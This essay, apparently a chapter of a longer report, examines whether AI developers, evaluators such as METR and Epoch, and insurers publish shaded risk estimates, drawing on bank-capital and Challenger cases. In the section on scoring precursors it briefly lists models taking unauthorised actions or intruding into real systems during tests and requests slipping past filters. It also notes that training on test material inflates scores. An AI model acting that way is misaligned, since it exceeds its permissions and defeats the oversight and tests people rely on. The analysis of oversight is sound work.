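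Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks it would, and asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed those companies.

The direction of the influence isn't clear, however. An investor in Anthropic gains if evaluators call its models safe. Someone who funds AI safety research probably also believes that AI is dangerous, and may prefer research that supports this view. A reader can't tell from the donor's name which of these matters more. The donor's share of the budget is more informative, because an evaluator can risk annoying one of twenty similar donors, but Epoch would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving.

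### What evaluators may publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let the company block publication. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a group devoted to helping clients use Claude, although that is a small part of its business.

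Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic's research speed that METR published on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

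Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI below the company's early-warning threshold of a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which was less certain. The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

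Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it placed the estimate on the side of a threshold that suited the company and left out how close the estimate was to that threshold. METR's figures are consistent with Anthropic's wording, because if AI caused 80% of a doubling, it would by itself have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. But METR did publish something that Anthropic had chosen not to emphasise, which is evidence that depending on the company for access had not kept it silent.

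Readers still had to trust METR's judgment. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A redaction is better than a veto, because readers at least know that something is missing, but it prevents the outside checking that Cotra wants. METR's staff can't fill the gap informally either, because METR (2026) tells them not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Readers therefore can't infer from their silence about a company what they have seen there.

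Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR could move to another building, but its evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to return to the company.

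OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but noted that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. No law required the promise or the agreements, so the evaluators had little means of holding OpenAI to the access Altman had promised.

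### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

Epoch AI was involved in a public dispute over funding from an AI developer. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the best models of the time almost always failed. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

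In January 2025, a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had seen most of the solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

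OpenAI stood to gain from a high score, since success at mathematics is good advertising. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had used a different version of the model with more computing power for its December result, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

Epoch's main remedy was to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model had learned the other answers in training, it should do noticeably worse on those 50. This check is useful but not very sensitive, because a model that solves about a quarter of the problems could score up to 13 percentage points lower on the 50 than on the other 250 by chance.

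Epoch also became more open about its funding. It now lists its larger clients and donors, promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data-access agreements, and, before taking on a project, considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works with OpenAI, including on a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data.

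## Insurers' estimates and the price of cover

An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay claims it didn't charge enough to cover. Developers and evaluators don't owe such payments when they rate a risk too low. Among those who estimate the risk from AI, insurers are therefore the most like bookmakers, who also set a price and pay if the event happens.

A bookmaker offers odds on both players in a match, so its odds set both an upper and a lower limit on the probability it believes. An insurer sells only one side of the bet. A customer who finds the cover too expensive can decline it, but can't take the insurer's side at the same price. If the insurer expects a profit, its premium therefore sets only an upper limit on its estimate.

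### Building a premium

Suppose an insurer believes that a customer has a 1% chance of losing $10 million next year. The expected loss is $100,000. The insurer adds $60,000 for the capital it must hold in case it has to pay and for the chance that its estimate is wrong. Expenses, such as staff and brokers' commissions, take 20% of the premium. The remaining 80% must cover the $160,000, so the premium is $160,000/0.8, or $200,000.

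That price implies a 2% chance of a claim, twice the insurer's own estimate. The $100,000 above the expected loss is called the loading. It makes up half of this premium, whereas the bookmaker's margin in the tennis example was about 5% of the money bet.

For ordinary risks, a reader can roughly remove the loading by multiplying the implied probability by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts insurers' usual target ratio at 40 to 60%, which reduces the implied 2% to between 0.8 and 1.2%. Woods, Moore and Simpson, in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, worked backwards from the prices that 26 American insurers had filed with regulators for cyberattack cover to the pattern of losses that would best explain them. Their answer depends on the loading they assume, because a high price can mean either large expected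 losses or a large loading.

The loading grows when many customers could claim at once. Take 1,000 policies like the one above. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and in all but the worst year in 200 it will face no more than 19. Insurance rules typically require enough capital for a year that bad. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and a single fault would trigger every claim. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs almost $10 billion of capital. If investors want 10% a year on their capital, the premiums are very different:

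| Per policy | Independent losses | One fault triggers every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Capital above expected losses | $90,000 | $9.9 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $9,000 | $990,000 |
| Premium, with expenses at 20% | $136,250 | $1,362,500 |
| Implied probability | 1.4% | 13.6% |

The insurer believes the probability is 1% in both cases. Anyone who applied the usual loss ratio to the second premium would infer an estimate of 5 to 8%.

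AI premiums may be even harder to separate into their components. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a formula that multiplies the likely size of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance of many claims at once. An insurer that doubled its probability estimate and halved one of the adjustments would charge the same price.

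### When cover is too cheap

Competition can push a premium below what the risk warrants. A company looking for cover usually asks several insurers for quotes and takes the cheapest, much as a bond issuer publishes the most favorable rating. If three insurers' estimates of a 4% risk vary as the three bond raters' did, the lowest again averages 2.67%.

If each insurer charges twice its estimate, the winning premium still averages 5.33% of the sum insured, so the markup makes the error in the winning estimate harder to see. But an insurer that wins with an estimate of 2% charges only 4%, and claims will use up the whole premium, leaving nothing for expenses. An insurer that keeps winning this way loses money, which gives it a reason to raise its prices or improve its estimates. Bond raters, by contrast, collected their fees whether or not the bonds defaulted. An insurer's correction can still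 take years if claims are rare, and a new firm may accept losses for a while to gain customers.

A premium can also leave out a risk that nobody has thought about. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, which implies a probability of zero. The attacks that month cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Neither price was a good estimate of the risk, because the first ignored it and insurers set the second after losing much of their capital.

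Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer might have to pay for an AI failure that it never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

### Nuclear insurance

The best evidence that insurers can estimate rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Trout, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues analysed premiums in 1981 and found that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned study had put the rate at one in 20,000. A review of actual incidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate.

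Loading can't explain a gap that large. Even if half the premium was loading that the analysts had not removed, the insurers' estimate would have been one in 800, still 25 times the official one. The insurers also inspected individual reactors and adjusted premiums based on what they found.

But the insurers stood to gain from a high estimate, and no rival could undercut them because their pool had a monopoly on this cover. They may have been right partly because they had a financial reason to estimate high and the official study's estimate was too low. This is also only one case, and Trout chose it while working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and benefits if people trust insurers' prices.

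### Why a premium reveals little about catastrophe

Nuclear insurers price only part of the risk because their policies have limits. Under American law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry shares the next $13 billion or so, and the government backs the rest.

An insurance premium doesn't reflect losses above the policy's limit. For example, two customers might each have a 1% chance of a loss and a policy that pays at most $10 million. The first customer's loss would always be $10 million, while the second's would be $10 million nine times in ten and $10 billion otherwise. The expected damage is $100,000 for the first and about $10.1 million for the second, but the insurer would pay $10 million for either customer's loss and could charge both the same premium.

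A premium doesn't reflect the risk of losses that the policy excludes. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures that originate with the supplier of the underlying AI model, because three suppliers account for over 80% of business use and one fault could affect thousands of customers. Policies with this exclusion would be easier to price, but their premiums would not indicate how likely such a fault is.

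A bookmaker also pays as soon as the match ends, but an insurer can dispute whether the policy covers a loss. To apply the exclusion for suppliers' faults, an insurer would have to show whether an error came from the original model or from the customer's changes to it. An insurer that expects to win such disputes can charge less without thinking the risk is lower.

The possibility of insolvency can lead an insurer to charge less than its own estimate of the risk implies. Suppose an insurer with $200 million sells a policy that pays $1 billion, and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a claim. The policy would have to cost $4 million to break even. But the insurer's owners can lose only their $200 million, so their expected loss is $0.8 million. They can therefore expect a profit if they sell the policy for $2 million, which implies a 0.2% chance of a claim. Capital rules are meant to prevent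 this, but a rule that requires insurers to prepare for the worst year in 200 does not cover a disaster expected once in 250.

Governments usually step in after large disasters, and people expect them to. AI Frontiers describes the American terrorism programme, under which insurers pay an initial share of claims and the government shares the extreme losses. An insurer then needs to price only its own share. The expectation of rescue can distort prices even without a formal programme, because a company that expects public help will pay less for insurance.

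Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none above that. The disasters that most concern AI developers' critics have no premium from which to infer a probability.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against AI failures, while others are adding AI exclusions to their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies.

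Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, mapped the market by checking 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions:

| Public position | Combinations of threat and product | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position, or not relevant | 969 | – |

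The table overstates how much cover insurers offer. Contracts are rarely public, so Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it, and they call the resulting count an upper bound. The table also gives a product with few customers the same weight as a standard policy held by thousands of companies, so affirmative cover can make up half the positions even though most of the exposure is silent.

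The map shows that insurers treat AI as many separate risks. Eight products cover false statements by AI models. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured against models becoming less accurate over time, and the insurer Coalition covers the cost of responding to deepfakes. By contrast, the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an exclusion that removes 39 of the 55 threats from the policies it applies to. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses if one AI supplier's failure hits the customers of many insurers at once.

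The coverage limits are small too. AIUC offers up to $50 million and Armilla, another specialist, up to $25 million. Google faces a single defamation claim of at least $110 million over its AI search summaries, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

An insurer might exclude AI from its cover because it thinks losses are likely, because the losses could all happen at once, or because it doesn't want to pay someone to study them. An exclusion alone therefore isn't evidence that the insurer's probability estimate is high.

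Demand seems strong. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, found that over 90% of the businesses it surveyed wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% extra for it. But respondents weren't committing to buy, and an extra 10% on an existing premium might not pay for much AI cover.

### Tests and claims

To price AI cover, insurers need to know how often a system will fail and what the failures will cost. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, judged in 2026 that the standard tests of AI models were "not designed to predict real-world loss." Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises the broker's reasons.

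Many tests measure whether a model can answer hard questions rather than whether it behaves consistently with customers. Developers also increasingly train models on the test material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. The best models now score about 95% or more on some tests, so the results barely distinguish one customer's risk from another's. The tests don't show whether many customers' systems would fail together, and no fixed set of questions can cover everything users might type.

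Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about testing the particular system a customer uses, with its own instructions, data and safeguards. They suggest insurers use the results in place of claims records until enough claims exist. Such tests would address some of Gallagher Re's objections, but the range of possible losses can still be wide after a clean result.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives no harmful answers in 1,000 test conversations. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer in 0.3% of conversations would pass that test about one time in 20. If it held a million conversations a year, it would give about 3,000 harmful answers. An insurer would still have to guess how many of those answers would lead to claims, and how large the claims would be.

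Gallagher Re also objects to developers restricting access to their most capable models. If independent testers can't examine those models, it expects insurers to charge more, cover less, or both. A higher premium would then reflect the insurer's ignorance rather than a higher estimate of the danger. As a broker, Gallagher Re benefits when insurers worry about risks they can't measure, but readers can check its objections about testing.

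### Firms that both certify and insure

AIUC and Armilla assess AI systems and also arrange insurance for them. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Armilla offers a warranty on AI products, and the products' makers can use the warranty to win over business customers.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurance makes such assessments more trustworthy, because an insurer has to pay when a certified product fails, whereas a firm that only sells certificates can keep its fee. They are right about the incentive, but Leung and colleagues describe both AIUC and Armilla as managing general agents, firms that insurers authorise to sell policies on their behalf. The insurers normally pay the claims, while the agent usually earns a commission on premiums and sometimes a share of the profit.

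A firm's share of the claims can determine whether it accepts a bad customer. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected claim is $500,000. An insurer that charged $50,000 for a certificate and $200,000 for the policy would lose money and should refuse. An agent that keeps the $50,000 fee and a $30,000 commission gains by accepting if it bears less than 16% of the claims. In that case, its main reason to be careful is that the insurer may later withdraw its authority to sell policies.

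Customers may also read the certificate as a general sign of safety, but the policy excludes some failures and pays only up to a limit. For harms outside the policy, the firm has no more at stake than any other certifier.

An advantage of these firms is that they should see which certified systems lead to claims, and could improve their tests accordingly. If they published how often systems with each grade failed, outsiders could check their calibration.

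### AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which AIUC led, warns that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out.

PYMNTS presented the $100 billion figure as AIUC's estimate of the losses a catastrophe could cause. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* more accurately called it "a risk scenario, not a forecast". Trout and colleagues assume a disaster of that size and ask what might follow. They don't derive the figure or give a probability for it, so it can't be compared with a developer's risk rating, and no outcome would prove it wrong.

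To support their estimate of a loss in the trillions, they cite two studies of hypothetical severe cyberattacks, published in 2014 and 2015, one of which involved the American power grid. They also compare the disaster to the attacks of September 2001, but those had a much smaller knock-on effect. By their own figures, the direct loss of life and property was about $56 billion in today's money and the total cost was about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. A $3 trillion loss from $100 billion of damage would be 30 times as much. They argue that the economy now depends heavily on investment in AI, which could make the effect larger, but they don't calculate by how much.

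Another of AIUC's figures is easier to check. The company estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output after ten years. It starts from a forecast by the International Monetary Fund that AI will raise American output by 5.4% over a decade, or about $1.97 trillion. The forecast depends on an index of how ready the country is for AI, which stands at 0.77. AIUC assumes that bad insurance would lower the index to 0.71 and good insurance would raise it to 0.79, and that the benefit from AI changes in proportion:

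$1.97 trillion × (0.79 − 0.71)/0.77 ≈ $205 billion.

The result depends heavily on the assumed change of 0.08 in the index. If insurance moved the index by only 0.02, the figure would be about $50 billion. But AIUC published each step of the calculation, so a reader who doubts the assumption can substitute another value.

AIUC would benefit if companies took both figures seriously, because it sells the cover and the audits that the report recommends. The report's other contributors include employees of the insurer QBE and the broker Aon, which could also gain business. Others work for Anthropic and OpenAI, which might benefit if governments agreed to pay for the largest losses. Contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the report.

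An insurer benefits from alarm only up to a point, because nobody will insure a risk that looks too large. AIUC does best if customers find AI frightening and insurers find it manageable. The report contains evidence for both views. The company found that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. A firm interested only in alarm would probably have left that finding out, though Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

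### Will insurance yield honest risk numbers?

Trout's case depends on the difference between risks that insurers know about but can't measure precisely and risks they haven't considered. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some found in court that their policies covered losses they thought they had excluded. AI catastrophe belongs to the first group, since insurers are already aware of the risk.

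Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, doubts that this is enough. It compares two urns of 20 marbles. In the first, one marble is amber, so the chance of drawing it is 1 in 20 and anyone can work out a fair bet. The second is made of frosted glass, and nobody knows how many of its marbles are amber. Gen Re likens much of the danger from AI to the second urn and argues that such a bet has no proper price. An insurer could still set a premium high enough to feel safe, but that premium would mostly reflect the insurer's caution.

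The record on cyberattacks is also weaker evidence of accurate estimates than it looks. Trout cites 2017, when two large attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses and insurers' loss ratio was still only 32.4%. But Trout also says a ratio below 40% suggests overpricing. Insurers may have survived those attacks by charging too much or limiting what they covered, rather than by estimating the risk well.

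The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise a different objection, that insurers have struggled to judge the risk of individual companies. Cyber premiums, for example, depend heavily on a customer's size and industry. Trout accepts much of this but replies that even crude prices would make developers pay more as they expand, and that insurers can refuse cover to companies that don't take basic precautions.

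That would be useful, but it would not produce the number readers want. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 5.5% chance. An insurer that uses 1% for all of them is right on average, but a reader who took 1% as the estimate for the tenth developer would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

Insurers will gradually collect claims data from the thousands of companies that use AI agents. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and averages are also less reliable with so few customers. Trout wants governments to require those developers to buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Investors in catastrophe bonds could take on part of the risk.

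A mutual would have access to the developers' expertise, and each member would have a reason to challenge a rival's low estimate, because it would share the cost of any disaster the rival caused. But every member would pay lower premiums if the mutual underestimated the total risk. Trout would therefore require the mutual to have a high financial rating, partly so that it could resist pressure from its members to underprice the risk.

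## How to detect a shaded estimate

Outsiders can't observe what a publisher believes. To find out whether a developer, an evaluator or an insurer has shaded an estimate, they have to compare it with evidence such as later events, other publishers' estimates or the publisher's own private figures. Any of these comparisons can make an honest publisher look dishonest.

### Comparison with outcomes

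The most direct check is to test calibration by comparing the published probabilities with how often the events happen. Researchers who did this for horse races found that horses with a morning-line chance of about 3% won only 1.1% of the time.

If one person put those horses' chances at 3% and another put them at 1.1%, and the lower figure was right, the results would favour it by 20 to 1 after about 370 starts on average. The 30 tracks in the study produced that many starts in less than a month.

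Catastrophes need a similar number of trials, but each trial takes a year. Take again the critic who puts the risk at 1% a year and the developer who puts it at 0.1%. A quiet year has a 99% chance if the critic is right and a 99.9% chance if the developer is, so it favours the developer by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. These factors multiply, so the number of quiet years *n* that favours the developer by 20 to 1 satisfies

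(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20,

which gives

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996/0.00905 ≈ 331.

Even if the developer is right, there is a 28% chance of a catastrophe before the 331 years are over.

Nuclear power has a much longer record, because hundreds of reactors run at once. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core melts (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 5,000. If the official American study's rate of one in 20,000 were right, the chance of three or more melts would have been only 4%, so that rate was probably too low. The nuclear insurers' figure of one serious accident in 400 reactor-years was too high by a larger factor, if a serious accident means a core melt.

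An estimate can be wrong without being shaded. Benjamin and colleagues attribute two of the three meltdowns to causes that analysts at the time had left out: poor control room instruments at Three Mile Island and operator mistakes at Chernobyl.

### Scoring precursors

Outsiders can get more trials by scoring forecasts of frequent events that might lead to a catastrophe. For an AI developer, these could include unauthorised actions by models during tests, dangerous requests that get past the filters, and hours when a monitoring system isn't running. The developer would publish the rate it expects for each event, and outsiders would compare it with the rate observed.

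For example, a developer might expect one intrusion into a real computer system per 100,000 test runs, while a critic expects one per 20,000. If the critic is right, the results of about 74,000 runs would on average favour the critic's estimate by 20 to 1. If the developer is right, it would take about 125,000 runs to favour the developer's estimate by as much. Anthropic's review of test runs with unintended internet access covered 141,006 runs, so a large developer already produces enough data for such a test.

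The weak point is the step from the precursor to the catastrophe, which remains a matter of judgment. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA knew that seals had eroded on earlier flights, but only a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in an experiment. Officials treated these precursors as evidence of safety and said there was "a safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

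### Tests for lopsided costs

A record of forecasts and outcomes can also show which kind of error a forecaster tries harder to avoid. In *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) assume that the forecaster used the available information well. They then work out how much worse one kind of error must be than the other, from the forecaster's point of view, for the published forecasts to be the best choice.

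A hypothetical finance ministry's forecasts of the budget deficit are too high 70% of the time. If the harm from an error is proportional to its size, raising every forecast slightly makes the forecasts worse in 70% of years and better in the other 30%. The ministry has no reason to change its forecasts only if forecasting too low is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad for it as forecasting too high by the same amount. The ministry may find an unexpectedly large deficit more embarrassing than an unexpectedly small one. Similar reasoning produced the estimate that The Weather Channel's viewers would have to mind unexpected rain 4.3 times as much as unexpected sunshine to justify its forecasts.

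Economists had often taken errors that lean in one direction as a sign that forecasters were irrational. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) found that the standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who loses more from errors in one direction than the other.

The method needs a lot of data. If 14 of the ministry's 20 forecasts were too high, the cost ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 7, so its costs might not be lopsided at all. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 1.7 to 3.2. Even a large sample may not be enough. In a doctoral thesis, Grolmusz (2023) describes "a serious identification problem" in the 2005 method, meaning that the same forecasts may fit more than one cost ratio.

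Researchers also can't tell from the ratio why a forecaster leans one way. An insurer whose loss forecasts are usually too high may want to justify higher premiums or avoid bankruptcy. To separate these motives, researchers need to see whether the forecasts change when the forecaster's stake changes.

### Banks with different stakes in the same estimate

Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from banks. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed, so banks short of capital had the most to gain from a low number.

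In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos studied large American loans that several banks had shared. They collected default probabilities from 15 banks for about 7,600 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan in each quarter, they compared every bank's estimate with the median estimate. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

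Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default probability. On average, a main capital ratio one percentage point lower went with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the 0.7% median. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks reached one percentage point, which could raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

The pattern also held within individual banks, whose estimates fell relative to other banks' when their own capital ratios fell. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because banks with little capital are bolder and sincerely see less risk. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for how selective each bank was, since some banks might lend only to companies they consider unusually safe. It was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which there is less public information to contradict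 an estimate.

The default probabilities reported by banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set their prices using information they had left out of their reports. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions.

Plosser and Santos compared the banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults. If every bank had halved its estimates, the median would have halved too, and the shading would not have shown up in the comparison.

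*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares estimates in which banks had a stake with estimates in which they didn't. German regulators approved each bank's models one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank's capital requirement therefore depended on its own estimates for some loans but not others, and it reported default probabilities for both. Two banks could also be rating the same company in the same year when only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

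The estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a company with the median default probability of 0.38%, this means an estimate of roughly 0.27 to 0.30%, which cuts the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Several other findings suggest that the lower estimates were too low:

- The loans whose capital depended on the banks' models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted, and the other loans showed no such bias.
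- The banks charged higher interest on the loans that they reported as safer, so they probably knew about the risk.
- For the same borrower in the same year, banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities.
- Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Behn and colleagues found the extra error in new lending. When a group of loans moved to the new rules, the banks did not lower their existing estimates. But by 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated the default rate by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before. The paper doesn't accuse the banks of fraud. A bank can get this result through many small modelling choices that each look defensible, and regulators had approved every model.

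Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared the same 16 large American, Canadian and European banks at different times from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported a daily trading loss that it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. Over the whole period, losses exceeded the reported figure on an average of 0.54 days a quarter, close to the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

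Because a crisis can cause unexpected losses even at an honest bank, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was low, its losses exceeded the reported limit much more often in the following three months. They estimate that a bank whose capital was one standard deviation below a truthful bank's understated its trading risk by about 20%. The average over all 12 years does not show this pattern.

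Comparing AI developers' risk ratings of their own models is a poor way to detect shading, because every developer gains from a low rating, just as banks that are short of capital all gain from reporting low risk. The comparison would be more informative if developers also rated each other's models, or if an evaluator paid by the developer and one funded by donors separately assessed the same model.

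A single gap between two such estimates would still be weak evidence of shading. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, partly because analysts can't list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. Honest estimates may therefore differ by a factor of ten. Banks at least agreed on what a default was, and the researchers studying them had thousands of loans, so honest disagreements could average out.

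### Public and private estimates

Outsiders can also compare what an organisation publishes with what its own staff believe. Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA's management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

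Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail varied in a similar way:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about 33 times lower than the customer's engineers, and the independent engineer gave the highest. This is the order you would expect from their stakes, but Feynman collected some of the figures in informal conversations, and other engineers might have given different answers.

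The engineers' private estimates were available before the accident, when the shuttle's flight record could not have settled their argument with management. The 24 safe flights favoured management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100 by a factor of only 1.27. After the fatal loss on the 25th flight, the whole record favoured the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1.

Feynman gave two possible explanations for NASA management's figure. The agency may have wanted to look perfect so that the government would keep funding it, or its managers may have believed the number because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Only the first is shading, and to tell the two apart, investigators would need evidence that the managers knew the engineers' estimates when they gave their own.

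Private estimates can also be wrong. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, recalculated the risk using what the agency had learned from 30 years of flights. Benjamin and colleagues report its result for the first flight as 1 in 12, about eight times the engineers' figure. They estimate that just before the Challenger accident, the true risk was about five times what a careful analysis of the known dangers would have shown. Frank engineers could have corrected the managers' optimism, but they couldn't have accounted for dangers that nobody had recognised.

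The commission could question NASA's staff, but outsiders rarely see a developer's private estimates. The nearest case so far is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, which was "less than two" in public and just under two in private. Staff who speak to outsiders may also be the most worried, or may have in mind a different event or period than the published rating covers. An anonymous survey that asked all the relevant staff one precisely defined question would avoid many of these problems.

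A publisher's behaviour sometimes reveals its private estimate, as the German banks' interest rates did. A developer's choices might do the same. If a developer called a risk negligible but spent heavily on insurance against it, readers could reasonably ask whether its private estimate was higher.

### Clustering at a threshold

Many rules depend on whether a number falls above or below a line, which gives publishers a reason to nudge numbers that are close to it. Without nudging, there should be about as many results just below the line as just above it. If each side were equally likely, 30 or more of 40 close results would fall on the side the publisher prefers only about once in 900 times.

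A cluster of estimates just below a limit can have an innocent cause. A developer that sees its model approaching the limit may stop training it or add safeguards, so that the actual risk stays below the limit. Researchers would need the earlier test results to see whether the developer had changed the model or only repeated the test until it got a better score.

Developers have published too few results for this test. Two of Anthropic's results fell close to a threshold, one above and one below. Claude Opus 4.6's research score was slightly too high to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher, and the August speed-up estimate was slightly below the early-warning level.

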